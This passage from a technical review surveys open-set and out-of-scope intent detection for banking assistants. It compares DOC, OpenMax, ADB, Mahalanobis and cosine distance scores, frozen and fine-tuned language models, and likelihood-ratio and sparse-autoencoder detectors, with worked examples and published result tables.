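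### One threshold per class

Shu, Xu and Liu (2017), in *DOC* ("deep open classification"), used a neural network that learns its own features from the words. The last layer has a separate sigmoid for each known class, which turns that class's logit d into a probability, 1 / (1 + exp(−d)). Each sigmoid learns to separate its class from the other known ones. The probabilities need not add up to 1, so they can all be low, and the system rejects a document if every probability is below the threshold for its class.

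A threshold of 0.5 would be the usual choice, but the training documents of a class mostly score close to 1, which leaves a wide gap for unknown documents to fall into. DOC raises the threshold by treating low-scoring documents as outliers. It assumes that the probabilities of a class's own training examples follow the lower half of a bell curve centred on 1. It adds a mirror image of each one above 1, computes the standard deviation σ of the whole set, and puts the threshold three standard deviations below 1, but never below 0.5:

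threshold = max(0.5, 1 − 3σ)

Suppose five lost-card sentences get probabilities of 0.99, 0.98, 0.96, 0.94 and 0.85. Their distances from 1 are 0.01, 0.02, 0.04, 0.06 and 0.15, and their mirror images on the other side of 1 are equally far away. The average squared distance is 0.00564, so σ is 0.075 and the threshold is 0.77. If "my card won't work abroad" gets 0.70 for lost card and less for the other intents, the assistant rejects it, whereas a threshold of 0.5 would have accepted it.

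The rule is sensitive to badly learned examples. Without the sentence at 0.85, the threshold would be 0.89. In a class of 100 sentences, three that score near 0 are enough to lower the threshold to 0.5, where the rule has no effect.

Like other designs with sigmoids, DOC leaves the region unbounded, although Shu and colleagues describe the higher threshold as reducing open space risk. Raising the threshold from a probability of 0.5 to 0.77 only moves the region's edge from a logit of 0 to about 1.2. This edge is on the side facing the other classes, where unknown documents are most likely to cause errors.

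### Tests on newsgroup posts and product reviews

Most of the early tests used 20 Newsgroups, a collection of about 19,000 posts from 20 online discussion groups. Researchers train on some of the groups, test on all 20, and count everything from the held-out groups as one unknown class. In *Open Set Text Classification using Convolutional Neural Networks*, Prakhya, Venkataram and Kalita fit Weibull distributions to a neural network's activations and combined the decisions of several detectors. They had first tried averaging each document's word vectors and measuring its cosine similarity to the mean, but the similarities were too close together to tell known from unknown, and sometimes overlapped.

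The table shows the three papers' macro-F1 scores in per cent. In the last column every group is known, so nothing should be rejected.

| Method | 25% of groups known | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1-vs-set machine | 49.7 | 55.7 | 55.0 | 57.7 |
| W-SVM, linear | 56.3 | 59.7 | 60.2 | 67.7 |
| Ordinary linear SVM with a threshold | 55.2 | 68.3 | 68.2 | 80.7 |
| cbsSVM | 59.3 | 70.1 | 72.0 | 85.2 |
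| Weibull ensemble | 66.8 | 68.6 | 68.5 | 78.7 |
| OpenMax, default settings | 35.7 | 59.9 | 76.2 | 91.9 |
| DOC | 82.3 | 85.2 | 86.2 | 92.6 |
| DOC, threshold fixed at 0.5 | 75.9 | 84.0 | 87.4 | 92.6 |

The two methods carried over most directly from images, the 1-vs-set machine and the W-SVM, did worse than an ordinary SVM with a probability threshold in five of the six open settings. The W-SVM did worse even though Fei and Liu set its threshold using the share of classes that would be unknown, which a real system would not know. They ran the 1-vs-set machine with the default pressures from the image experiments. It is also far behind when every class is known, which suggests that its far plane cuts off many ordinary documents.

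OpenMax has the lowest score when 25% of the groups are known, but beats cbsSVM when 75% are. Shu and colleagues ran it with its default tail of 20, because tuning the tail requires examples of unknown classes. They had about 600 training documents per class, so the tail covered about 3% of them, not very different from its share of an ImageNet class. The small number of classes is a more likely cause of the low score than the tail size. With five known groups, an activation vector has only five numbers, so it can record little of the pattern across related classes that OpenMax relies on.

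Most of DOC's lead over OpenMax comes from replacing softmax with sigmoids. With 25% of classes known, that change adds 40 points and the fitted thresholds add another 6. With 75% known, the fitted thresholds lower the score by about a point. DOC also starts from a better classifier than cbsSVM does, as the last column shows, so its lead over cbsSVM combines better features with better rejection.

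A second collection, of Amazon reviews for 50 kinds of product, gave smaller differences. With 25% of the kinds known, OpenMax scored 41.6, cbsSVM 55.7 and DOC 61.2. With 75% known, OpenMax scored 64.2, cbsSVM 58.6 and DOC 66.6. DOC scored 69.8 with every kind known, so at 75% the difficulty of telling products apart is mostly what limits its score. In a smaller version with ten kinds of product, two of them known, the Weibull ensemble scored 79.7 and the 1-vs-set machine 59.2, but cbsSVM, with its loose balls, scored only 45.0. The ensemble lost its lead over cbsSVM once seven or more of the ten were known.

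These results come from documents that Shu and colleagues cut or padded to 2,000 words. A long post about motorcycles contains many words that reveal its subject, whereas an unsupported request to a bank may differ from a supported one by a single word, such as "abroad".

### From documents to short requests

Zhang, Xu and Lin (2020), in *Deep Open Intent Classification with Adaptive Decision Boundary*, tested the same ideas on three datasets whose inputs average between 8 and 12 words: the 77 banking intents, CLINC150, and titles of programming questions from Stack Overflow, sorted into 20 classes. Every method they compared used features from BERT, a pretrained language model.

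Their own method, ADB, returns to Fei and Liu's ball. The centre is the mean feature vector of the intent's examples, and training adjusts the radius. If D_i is the distance of example i from the centre of its intent and Δ is the radius of that intent's ball, the quantity to minimise is the average of

|D_i − Δ|

An example outside the ball increases the radius and one inside reduces it, which the paper describes as balancing empirical risk against open space risk. However, the formula does not measure open space. With 768 features, a 1% larger radius multiplies the volume of the ball by about 2,000 but hardly changes the average that the formula computes.

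The formula averages the absolute difference between the radius and each training example's distance from the centre, so the radius that minimises it is the median distance. For distances of 2, 3, 3, 4 and 8, that radius is 3, and for larger classes about half of the training examples would fall outside their own ball. If ADB also rejected half of the known requests in use, its F1 on known intents could not exceed 67%, yet it reached 86% to 89% when 75% of intents were known. The stated objective therefore does not fully explain ADB's results. Either the radii end up larger than the formula implies, or new requests lie closer to the centre than the training examples did.

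Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Discriminative Representations and Decision Boundaries for Open Intent Detection*, reran the comparison on a common software platform. They added DA-ADB, a version that trains the features to separate each intent's examples more clearly from the next-nearest intent. They also adapted ARPL, the specialised method that did about as well as the maximum logit on images. ARPL's performance collapsed when they applied it directly to requests, and recovered only when they first trained the features on the known intents. The table gives their macro-F1 scores, calculated from average precision and average recall.

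| Method | Banking, 25% known | Banking, 75% | CLINC150, 25% | CLINC150, 75% | Stack Overflow, 25% | Stack Overflow, 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax, threshold 0.5 | 49.9 | 84.3 | 51.2 | 83.5 | 37.5 | 78.7 |
| OpenMax | 53.2 | 85.0 | 63.0 | 71.2 | 45.4 | 80.9 |
| DOC | 65.7 | 83.8 | 75.9 | 87.9 | 57.3 | 84.4 |
| ARPL, adapted | 64.0 | 85.2 | 73.4 | 86.0 | 62.6 | 83.9 |
| ADB | 71.6 | 86.1 | 78.2 | 88.9 | 79.9 | 86.1 |
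| DA-ADB | 73.7 | 85.7 | 79.9 | 88.4 | 82.8 | 86.8 |

ADB beat OpenMax in all nine combinations of collection and share of known intents, by 1 to 35 points. Both methods compute one mean per class and reject requests that lie too far from it, but OpenMax sets the limit from the outermost examples and ADB from all of them. This is the best evidence that bounded regions transfer to short text while the Weibull fit adds little. However, ADB measures distance among the 768 features and OpenMax among the logits, which may also explain part of the gap.

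ADB's advantage depends on the share of intents that are known. With 75% of the banking intents known, the six methods are within 2.5 points of one another. The large gaps appear when only a quarter of the intents are known, so that most test requests are unknown, whereas a bank's customers mostly ask for supported services. On Stack Overflow, softmax with a threshold of 0.5 got 28% of all titles right when 25% of the classes were known, so it can't have rejected many. A better threshold would have helped it. The comparison also omits the maximum logit, which a supporter of the third view would want to see.

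The baseline scores also changed between the two papers. On Stack Overflow with half the classes known, DOC's macro-F1 rose from 62.8 in 2020 to 76.8 in 2022, which reduced ADB's lead over DOC from 23 points to 9. OpenMax's scores changed by 2 points at most.

### Twenty examples out of a hundred

Extreme value theory describes rare values, so the Weibull fit assumes that a class has enough examples for its outermost ones to be rare. The 20 examples in OpenMax's tail are at most 2% of an ImageNet class but 20% of a CLINC150 intent, which has 100 training sentences. About 1% of the known images in an ImageNet class lie beyond the middle of the tail, compared with 10% of the known requests in a CLINC150 intent. For those requests, OpenMax removes at least half of the top logit if that logit's rank weight is 1.

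Shrinking the tail in proportion doesn't solve the problem. Two per cent of 100 sentences is two sentences, too few to fit the Weibull distribution's three parameters (shift, scale and shape). For 20 examples to make up only two per cent of the data, every intent would need about 1,000 sentences. The designer of a typical assistant therefore has to choose between a tail too short to fit and one that is no longer extreme.

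The published scores only partly support the tail as the cause of OpenMax's lower F1 on known intents. With 75% of CLINC150's intents known, OpenMax scored 71 on them, against 84 for softmax, as expected if it rejected too many supported requests. But with half of the intents known and the same number of sentences per intent, it beat softmax by 7 points. On the banking collection, which has about 117 sentences per intent, it matched softmax or was slightly ahead on known intents. Something else must therefore explain at least part of the drop on CLINC150.

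Both ADB papers varied the amount of labelled data. With a fifth of CLINC150's training sentences, an intent has 20 examples, so a tail of 20 covers the whole class and the fit describes typical requests. OpenMax's accuracy dropped sharply with less data in the 2020 paper, but in the 2022 paper OpenMax often did better with less data. Zhang and colleagues called its results unstable and attribute this to the class means, which OpenMax computes only from correctly classified examples, so adding or removing a few sentences can shift them.

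Tuning the tail improved OpenMax but left it well behind DOC in the one direct test, which used images of handwriting. Shu, Xu and Liu (2018), in *Unseen Class Discovery in Open-World Classification*, tried tails of up to 2,000 on held-out characters and found that 1,000 worked best. On a collection of handwritten letters and digits, this tail size raised the share of unknown characters that OpenMax caught from 7% to 24%, while a network built on DOC caught 47%. A tail of 1,000 was more than 40% of the training images in each class, so even on images the best fit included far more than extreme values. Shu and colleagues developed DOC, so an independent comparison would be more convincing, but the result weakens the argument that OpenMax failed on text only because nobody had tuned it.

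### One centre or several

All these methods except DOC represent each class by one centre. Bendale and Boult did so "for simplicity" and suggested several means per class as future work, because objects of the same class can appear in different contexts, such as a baseball on a desk and one in a pitcher's hand. They expected a good network to smooth out such differences. Requests with the same intent can differ in phrasing. "I left my card in a taxi" and "I need a new card because mine has gone" ask for the same service but share few words.

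Suppose that, on some feature, sentences that describe the loss lie between 1 and 2, and sentences that ask for a replacement lie between 8 and 9. The smallest single ball that includes them all has its centre at 5 and a radius of 4, so it accepts everything from 1 to 9. Three quarters of that interval contains no examples, and any unsupported request that falls there is accepted. Two balls with a radius of 0.5 would cover the same sentences and none of the empty space.

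Early results on documents were mixed. In Prakhya and colleagues' tables, Doan and Kalita's method, which represents each class by several dense regions, beat cbsSVM by 2 to 4 points on 20 Newsgroups but lost to it by 4 points on 20 kinds of product review when half of them were known. For intents, Li, Ouyang and colleagues (2024) replaced the single boundary per intent with several in *Multi-Granularity Open Intent Classification via Adaptive Granular-Ball Decision Boundary*.

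*A Multi-cluster Boundary Learning Method for Out-of-Scope Intent Detection via MiniLM Embedding* takes the idea further with a small pretrained model, MiniLM, that turns each sentence into 384 numbers. The method divides the examples of each intent into two clusters and gives each cluster its own ball, with radius

r = μ + λσ

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the distances from the cluster's examples to its centre. It measures each feature in units of its spread within the cluster. A request counts as known if it falls inside any ball, and two further small models then choose the intent.

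λ is set to 0.5 for CLINC150 and 1 for the other two collections, which makes the limits tight. If the distances followed a bell curve, a radius half a standard deviation above the mean would leave out 31% of a cluster's own examples, and one standard deviation would leave out 16%, although some of them might fall inside a neighbouring ball. DOC allows three standard deviations.

The scores reflect that choice. The table shows F1 on known intents and on the unknown class when 75% of the intents are known.

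| Method | CLINC150, known / unknown | Stack Overflow, known / unknown | Banking, known / unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenMax | 71.1 / 75.2 | 83.0 / 49.7 | 85.5 / 53.0 |
| ADB | 89.0 / 84.9 | 86.9 / 74.1 | 86.4 / 67.3 |
| DA-ADB | 88.4 / 86.0 | 87.7 / 74.6 | 85.9 / 69.4 |
| Two balls per intent | 66.3 / 87.1 | 80.2 / 75.6 | 70.3 / 86.5 |

The two-ball method has the best F1 for unknown requests in all nine settings. On the banking collection, its lead at this level is 17 points. But it trails ADB by 7 to 23 points on known intents, and its overall accuracy is lower than ADB's on all three collections. The paper attributes the weak results on known intents to the models that choose the intent. Some of the loss must also come from the tight balls, since rejecting a supported request lowers the score for that request's intent.

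The experiment makes it hard to credit the second centre for the results. The paper does not compare one centre with two while keeping everything else the same. It used some out-of-scope requests to set λ, which ADB does not need. Its figures for the older methods are almost identical to those in the DA-ADB paper, but it split the collections into training and test sets differently, so the methods probably were not tested on the same requests. Using two clusters also halves the data, leaving about 45 training sentences per cluster in CLINC150, from which the method has to estimate the spread of 384 separate features.

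The paper's clearest result is how much the features matter. When the researchers replaced MiniLM with SmolLM, a language model six times its size, for the decision to accept or reject, F1 for the unknown class fell from 94 to 45 with 25% of the Stack Overflow classes known, and from 94 to 64 on the banking collection. Changing the model that measures the distances therefore mattered almost as much as choosing between ADB and OpenMax, where ADB led by 56 and 37 points in the same settings.

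## Whether distance between text representations measures novelty

A distance between vectors can reflect only the information they contain, as swapping MiniLM for SmolLM showed. The second dispute is therefore whether distance scores developed for images still separate known from unknown inputs when the features come from a pretrained language model.

### From a sentence to one vector

A language model splits a request into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a vector for each token at every layer. Measuring distance requires a single vector for the whole request. For models such as BERT and RoBERTa, which process all the tokens together, this is usually the vector of a special token at the start. Uppaal, Hu and Li (2023) found in *Is Fine-tuning Needed?* that averaging the vectors of all the tokens gives almost identical detection results. Large language models process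 text from left to right, so only the last token's vector depends on every word. Liu, Zhan and colleagues (2023) use this vector in *How Good Are LLMs at Out-of-Distribution Detection?*

Pretraining on a wide range of text changes what "far from the data" means. The image network trained only on aeroplanes, cats and trucks had no features for telling dogs from cats, but a pretrained language model has processed text about mortgages, football and lost cards before the bank supplies its first example. "Known" therefore means only the bank's examples, not everything in the model's training data.

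This helps, because the vector for a mortgage question probably differs from the vector for a balance question even if nobody trained the model to separate them. But the vector also varies with topic, style, length and format, and the distance between two vectors combines all these differences, whether or not they matter to the bank.

### What cosine distance ignores

Many text detectors use cosine distance, which is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between two vectors. The vectors (1, 0) and (10, 0) point the same way, so their cosine distance is 0, although their Euclidean distance is 9. Suppose a detector accepts everything within a cosine distance of 0.1 of (1, 0), or an angle of about 26 degrees. The accepted region is a cone that widens without limit, so it includes (1000, 400), which is more than 1,000 units away, but excludes (1, 0.5), which is half a unit away.

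Bendale and Boult note in *Towards Open Set Deep Networks* that cosine distance lacks the compact abating property. In their ImageNet tests, however, OpenMax did only marginally worse with cosine distance than with their mixture of cosine and Euclidean distance.

A common repair is to scale every vector to length 1 before measuring. Both (1, 0) and (10, 0) become (1, 0), and the Euclidean distance between two scaled vectors a and b depends only on the angle between them:

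‖a − b‖² = 2 × (1 − cos θ)

The threshold of 0.1 now corresponds to a Euclidean distance of 0.45 on a circle of radius 1, and the accepted region is an arc covering 14% of the circle. The formal condition holds in the scaled space because the score falls with distance and the region is bounded.

The detector still accepts the same inputs, including (1000, 400), because scaling moves the whole cone onto the arc. Boundedness also stops being informative, since every region of a circle is bounded, even the whole circle. A designer who scales the vectors has to check how much of the circle the detector assigns to each class.

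Scaling also discards vector length, which separated known from unknown images in Vaze and colleagues' small networks. Losing it may matter less for text. Podolskiy, Lipin and colleagues found in *Revisiting Mahalanobis Distance for Transformer-Based Out-of-Domain Detection* (2021) that the centres of CLINC150's 150 intents had nearly equal lengths, averaging 19.75 with a standard deviation of 0.23. Those lengths are for known intents only, so the vectors of unsupported requests could still be shorter or longer.

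Scaling also doesn't remove a component that all sentences share. The vectors (100, 1) and (100, −1) have a cosine of 0.9998, although they differ completely in the second feature. Liu and colleagues found that the average cosine between pairs of CLINC150 sentences was 0.999 (an angle of about 2 degrees) for a large version of RoBERTa and 0.47 (about 62 degrees) for the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA, a family of language models from Meta. A threshold of 0.1 on cosine distance, which is one minus the cosine, would accept practically every sentence with RoBERTa and reject most of them with LLaMA. The sentences may still be ranked correctly with both models, which would give a high AUROC, but a threshold chosen for one model can't be reused for the other.

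### Mahalanobis distance after training on intents

Podolskiy and colleagues tested distances on three collections of requests, CLINC150, ROSTD and SNIPS. The unknown requests in ROSTD are mostly vague or emotional remarks. SNIPS has seven intents, about three quarters of which are known in each split. They fine-tuned each pretrained network by continuing its training on labelled examples of the known intents, without using any unknown requests. The table gives AUROC in per cent, averaged over ten runs.

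| Classifier and score | CLINC150 | ROSTD | SNIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word counts, softmax | 91.5 | 94.2 | 92.4 |
| Convolutional network, Mahalanobis | 95.2 | 98.1 | 87.1 |
| RoBERTa, softmax | 97.1 | 99.3 | 95.3 |
| RoBERTa, Mahalanobis | 98.4 | 99.8 | 97.6 |

The Mahalanobis distance did best with RoBERTa on all three collections, but most of the gain over word counts came from the better network, as the third view would predict. On CLINC150, replacing word counts with RoBERTa added 5.6 points when both used the softmax score, and replacing that score with the distance added another 1.3. These unknown requests are also not very hard to spot, since the word-count classifier, which ignores word order, already ranks more than nine pairs in ten correctly.

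Euclidean distance did far worse than any version of the Mahalanobis distance. Suppose the supported requests have a variance of 4 along one direction of feature space and 0.01 along another. A supported request differs from its intent's mean by 2 in the first direction and 0.1 in the second. An unsupported request differs from the same mean by 1 in both. The Euclidean distances are 2.0 and 1.4, so the unsupported request looks more familiar. The Mahalanobis calculation divides each squared difference by the variance in that direction, which gives 1 + 1 = 2 for the supported request and 0.25 + 100 = 100.25 for the unsupported one.

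Podolskiy and colleagues found this pattern in fine-tuned RoBERTa. Training pushed the intent centres to right angles with one another and drew each intent's requests close to its centre. Supported requests therefore vary mainly along about 150 directions, and out-of-scope requests stand out in the remaining directions. The pattern did not appear in RoBERTa before fine-tuning or in the convolutional network. The score worked about as well with one mean for all intents as with one mean per intent, so the labels seem to matter mostly for shaping the features.

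The remaining errors were mainly near unknowns. On CLINC150, the detector accepted "read my friend's text message", which matches no intent but resembles the one for sending a text message. On SNIPS, results fell sharply when only one of two similar intents was known, such as searching for film screenings and searching for creative works. Some of the top errors on CLINC150 were mistakes in the collection itself, including a request for today's weather forecast labeled out of scope although weather is one of the intents.

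### A change of style and a change of class

Whether a score detects the right kind of difference depends on which parts of the input it uses. Arora, Huang and He (2021), in *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, divide the features of a text into semantic features s, which are related to its class y, and background features b, such as genre and formality, which are the same for every class. A background shift is thus close to what earlier sections called a covariate shift. If the two kinds of features are independent, Bayes' rule gives

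p(y | x) ∝ p(x | y) p(y) = p(b) p(s | y) p(y) ∝ p(s | y) p(y)

The factor p(b) is the same for every class and cancels out, so an ideal classifier's softmax score doesn't change when only the style changes. The density of the whole text, p(x) = p(b) p(s), depends on both style and meaning. Independence of b and s is assumed for convenience, and Arora, Huang and He describe it as a simplification.

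They tested the prediction on 14 pairs of text collections with two detectors. One used the softmax score of a fine-tuned RoBERTa. The other used perplexity, a measure of how improbable each successive token is, from a GPT-2 of similar size fine-tuned on the known texts. Perplexity estimates density directly and is not a distance between vectors, but it shows what happens when a score reacts to everything in a text. The table gives AUROC in per cent for four of the pairs.

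| Known texts | Unknown texts | Perplexity | Softmax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews from SST-2 | Film reviews from IMDB | 97.9 | 66.2 |
| Film reviews from SST-2 | Reviews of businesses | 98.7 | 57.5 |
| Five classes of news | 36 other classes of news | 60.2 | 78.9 |
| Four classes of Wikipedia entry | Ten other classes | 75.4 | 88.8 |

Perplexity performed best in 11 of the 12 tests in which the source or style changed, and softmax performed best in both tests with new classes. The softmax result is more useful to a bank, because many of the texts that perplexity flagged did not need rejecting. The model trained on SST-2 correctly classified 92% of the IMDB reviews and 94% of the business reviews, about the same accuracy as on SST-2 itself.

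Perplexity also failed on texts that repeated the phrase "and true is true" five times. Its AUROC fell to 20%, far below chance, because repeated words are easy for a language model to predict. If a customer pastes the same unsupported request several times, the message might therefore look more familiar with each copy.

### A frozen model groups texts by domain

Uppaal and colleagues tested whether a detector needs fine-tuning. They used an unchanged RoBERTa to compute vectors for the texts, then scored each new text by its Mahalanobis distance from the known texts or, after scaling the vectors to unit length, by its distance to the nearest known text. The known texts were 20 Newsgroups posts, and the unknown ones came from seven other collections, including film reviews, image captions, news and CLINC150's out-of-scope requests.

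The frozen model reached an AUROC of 99% to 100% on all seven. After ordinary fine-tuning on the newsgroup labels, the AUROC of the nearest-neighbour score fell to between 92% and 97%. The distances became worse at detecting novelty as fine-tuning went on. In one series on short passages from a reasoning test, going from one pass through the data to ten raised accuracy on the known groups from 81% to 86% but lowered the Mahalanobis AUROC from 95.5% to 91.9%.

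The test on assistant requests does not show that a frozen model can tell an unsupported request from a supported one, because it compared the requests with newsgroup posts, which differ in length, format and subject. Another test used two collections of film reviews with the same two classes, positive and negative. The frozen model flagged the second collection as unknown with a Mahalanobis AUROC of 99.6%. Arora, Huang and He had found that a classifier trained on the first collection labelled 89% of the second correctly, so this detector would discard many reviews that the classifier could handle.

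The order reversed when the known and unknown texts came from the same source, and the fine-tuned model did better than the frozen one. Uppaal and colleagues divided the classes of a news collection into two groups, keeping similar ones such as "Arts" and "Arts & Culture" together. The frozen model's AUROC was 82% with the nearest-neighbour score and 55% with the Mahalanobis distance, which is hardly better than guessing. Fine-tuning on the known classes raised these to 92.5% and 88%.

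The angles between the vectors explain the reversal. Before fine-tuning, the average angle between the centres of two news classes was 3 degrees, while a typical text lay 9 degrees from the centre of its own class. The classes therefore overlapped almost completely, and texts from the unknown classes fell into the same cluster. Fine-tuning moved the centres about 89 degrees apart, which left room between the classes for texts that belonged to none of them. It also broke up the single compact cluster that had made far unknowns easy to detect, and texts from other sources then sometimes landed near one of the new class clusters.

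### Larger language models

Liu and colleagues repeated the comparison with LLaMA models of 7 to 65 billion parameters. Frozen models of every size reached an AUROC of at least 99% with cosine distance on far unknowns, when the known texts were film reviews or newsgroup posts. For near unknowns, they took one domain of CLINC150 at a time and treated half of its intents as known and the rest as unknown. The table gives AUROC in per cent for cosine distance.

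| Model | Banking intents | Travel intents |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B, frozen | 89.1 | 88.7 |
| LLaMA-13B, frozen | 90.3 | 92.2 |
| LLaMA-30B, frozen | 91.0 | 92.8 |
| LLaMA-65B, frozen | 95.6 | 97.6 |
| LLaMA-7B, fine-tuned | 96.4 | 97.8 |

Using a larger model helps, but fine-tuning the smallest model on the known intents helped slightly more than making the frozen model nine times larger. Fine-tuning also took few examples. With five per intent, the fine-tuned 7B model reached 96.2% on the banking intents. The Mahalanobis distance needs more than one example per intent to estimate spread, and with only one its AUROC was exactly 50%.

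The fine-tuning method also mattered. When earlier work replaced a language model's output layer with a classifier, distances became less reliable as training went on. Liu and colleagues instead trained LLaMA to write out the name of the intent, which kept unknown texts separate from the clusters of known intents for longer.

They attribute the success of cosine distance with LLaMA to its more evenly spread vectors, and RoBERTa's weaker results to its vectors lying in a narrow cone. The evidence for this is indirect. With cosine distance, fine-tuned RoBERTa reached only 79% on the banking intents, against 96% for fine-tuned LLaMA-7B, but the narrow cone was measured in RoBERTa before fine-tuning. Podolskiy and colleagues found that fine-tuning spreads the intent centres to right angles, so the cone may have been gone by the time RoBERTa was tested. LLaMA-7B is also about 20 times larger,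 which could explain the difference on its own. Even LLaMA misclassified "what is the balance on my bills" as a question about a bank balance.

### Comparing two language models, and tracing features through layers

The result on perplexity suggests correcting for how unusual a text is in general. *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector* (2024) does this with a likelihood ratio, which compares a text's probability under a model fine-tuned on the known texts with its probability under the original model. The invented log-probabilities below illustrate the comparison.

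| Request | Original model | Fine-tuned model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balance please | −12 | −5 | 7 |
| My plastic went down a storm drain | −45 | −38 | 7 |
| What is your mortgage rate? | −24 | −22 | 2 |

The fine-tuned model alone would rank the lost-card request as the least familiar because its wording is rare. The difference between the two models' scores ranks the mortgage question as the least familiar instead. In terms of the Bayes ratio discussed earlier, the original model stands in for the distribution of unknown requests, which the designer does not have. This substitution works to the extent that unknown requests resemble ordinary text.

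Shaheen and Mendelson (2026), in *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions*, used this ratio as the baseline for a detector that needs no fine-tuning. The detector uses sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite a model's internal vector as a much longer list of features, most of them zero. Many of these features match recognisable concepts, such as company earnings. At each layer, the method averages the features over the tokens of a text, discards those that are active too often across all kinds of text, and keeps the ten strongest.

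It then estimates how often, in known texts, a feature i at one layer is followed by a feature j at the next:

p(j | i) = (C(i, j) + α) / (N(i) + αD)

C(i, j) is the number of known texts in which the pair occurs, N(i) is the sum of C(i, j) over all j, and D is the number of features, about 16,000. The constant α gives pairs that never occurred a nonzero probability. A new text scores as unusual if its pairs have low probabilities on average.

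Shaheen and Mendelson tested the method on the 2- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma-2, a family of open language models from Google. The table gives AUROC in per cent.

| Known and unknown texts | Sparse features, 2B / 9B | Likelihood ratio, 2B / 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Newsgroup posts and four other collections | 92–99 / 95–99 | 99.8–99.9 / 99.5–99.9 |
| One class of news and three others | 88–98 / 81–90 | 73–82 / 73–79 |
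| ROSTD | 95.3 / 94.5 | 97.3 / 95.5 |
| SNIPS | 97.0 / 90.0 | 97.5 / 98.0 |
| CLINC150 | 73.9 / 83.6 | 86.6 / 84.9 |

The method clearly beats the likelihood ratio on news but is weakest on CLINC150. Shaheen and Mendelson attribute this to a "representation resolution mismatch", meaning that the 150 intents are narrower than the concepts the sparse features capture, so different intents activate mostly the same features. The 9B model does better, which fits their explanation.

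The breadth of the known set may also be a cause. The method treats all 150 intents as one known group, and they cover ten domains of everyday life, so almost any ordinary request will contain familiar pairs of features. In the news test, the known group was a single class. A test with 15 narrow intents from one domain would help separate the two explanations. Fine-tuned RoBERTa scored 98.4% on the same collection, which shows that narrow intents are not an obstacle if the features have been trained on their labels.

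Some of the method's errors on news are debatable. When business news was the known class, it accepted technology stories such as "Intel Posts Higher Profit, Sales", which a reader could reasonably file under business. Scores for near unknowns therefore depend partly on how consistently the people who built a collection separated its classes.

### The gap between far and near unknowns

AUROC understates the difference a bank would see between far and near unknowns. The next table shows the share of unknown texts that are accepted when the threshold accepts 95% of known ones, from Uppaal and colleagues' tests with RoBERTa and Liu and colleagues' tests with LLaMA.

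| Model and score | Far unknowns accepted | Near unknowns accepted |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, frozen, nearest neighbour | 0–2% | 85% |
| RoBERTa, frozen, Mahalanobis | 0–1% | 94% |
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned, nearest neighbour | 16–41% | 47% |
| LLaMA-7B, frozen, cosine | 0–1% | 59–74% |
| LLaMA-65B, frozen, cosine | 0–1% | 8–20% |
| LLaMA-7B, fine-tuned, cosine | 1% | 5–15% |

The near unknowns are news classes in the RoBERTa rows and intents in the LLaMA rows, so only rows for the same model family are comparable. Within each family, a frozen model rejects nearly all unknowns from another domain but, except at the largest size, accepts most unknowns from the same domain. Fine-tuning narrows this gap, with a considerable drawback for RoBERTa and almost none for LLaMA.

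The near unknowns matter most for the bank, whose customers are more likely to ask for an unsupported banking service than for a football score. If 500 of 10,000 requests are unsupported, and all 500 are near unknowns like the banking intents in Liu and colleagues' test, the assistant accepts about 294 of them with the frozen 7B model and about 74 with the fine-tuned model. With either model, it also rejects 475 supported requests, so only 30% of its rejections are correct with the frozen model and 47% with the fine-tuned model.

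Distance can also treat a familiar request as new. In the SCOPE experiments, the Mahalanobis score rejected every paraphrase. A linear classifier clearly beat that score in a SCOPE test on banking intents. The vectors evidently contained much of the information needed to tell the intents apart, but the distance gave that information too little weight relative to the other differences between sentences.

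## Requests that are ambiguous, nested or compound

The distance-based methods in the last section represent each request as a single vector, and the tests give it a single correct label, either a supported intent or "unknown". The third dispute is whether typed requests fit that scheme. Some match two intents, some are too vague to match any single intent, and others combine something the bank does with something it doesn't.

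### Classes inside other classes

Scheirer and colleagues assume that an input is positive or negative for a class, "but not both", which rules out nested classes. In their formalism, an input x lies in the region of class 1 if that class is its most probable label:

P(x, 1) = max over y of P(x, y)

Intents are often nested. A bank might have a "card problem" intent for customers who need its card team, which contains the narrower intent "lost card". If the bank supports both, "I left my card in a taxi" belongs to both. Suppose the people who labelled the training sentences chose "lost card" for 60% of such messages and "card problem" for 40%. The definition then places the message outside the "card problem" region, even though every lost card is a card problem.

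A softmax classifier also handles the message badly. If well calibrated, it gives the lost card intent a probability of about 0.6, so a threshold of 0.7 rejects a clear request that matches two supported intents. Separate sigmoids, as in DOC, can give both intents a high probability, but only if the training sentences carry both labels.

A request can also be broader than every intent on the list. In the earlier example of overlap, customers with supported requests and customers with unsupported ones both sent the message "card problem".

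*NLU++* (Casanueva, Vulić and colleagues, 2022) is a collection of 3,080 requests to banks and hotels in which one request can have several intents. Its labels are reusable parts called intent modules. "Why can't I cancel this standing order?" has four: why, cancel, standing order and not working. Banking requests have 2.25 modules on average. "The savings one", a reply to a question such as which account the customer wants to close, has only the savings module. A scheme with one label per request has no suitable label for that fragment, which isn't a complete intent but is still in scope.

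### Ambiguity and novelty

Suppose the bank's list consists of lost card, forgotten PIN and transfer money. The logits below are invented and follow that order.

| Message | Logits | Maximum softmax probability | Maximum logit | Best reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I left my card in a taxi | 7, 1, 0 | 1.00 | 7 | Block the card |
| card | 5, 5, 0 | 0.50 | 5 | Ask what is wrong with it |
| Who won the match last night? | 0.2, 0.1, 0 | 0.37 | 0.2 | Decline |

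The softmax score is low for both "card" and the football question, so a threshold of 0.7 rejects both. The maximum logit separates them, but a threshold of 2 accepts "card" and sends the customer to whichever intent is slightly ahead. The bank needs both scores, and could decline a request when the maximum logit is below 2, ask a clarifying question when the logit is high enough but the softmax score is below 0.7, and otherwise carry out the request.

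Researchers call uncertainty that comes from the data aleatoric, and uncertainty about a model's parameters epistemic. If a customer's whole request is "card", the uncertainty about which service they want is aleatoric, because a million more training sentences would not resolve it. Novelty fits neither term well, since a model with almost no uncertainty about its parameters can still receive a question on a new topic, such as football.

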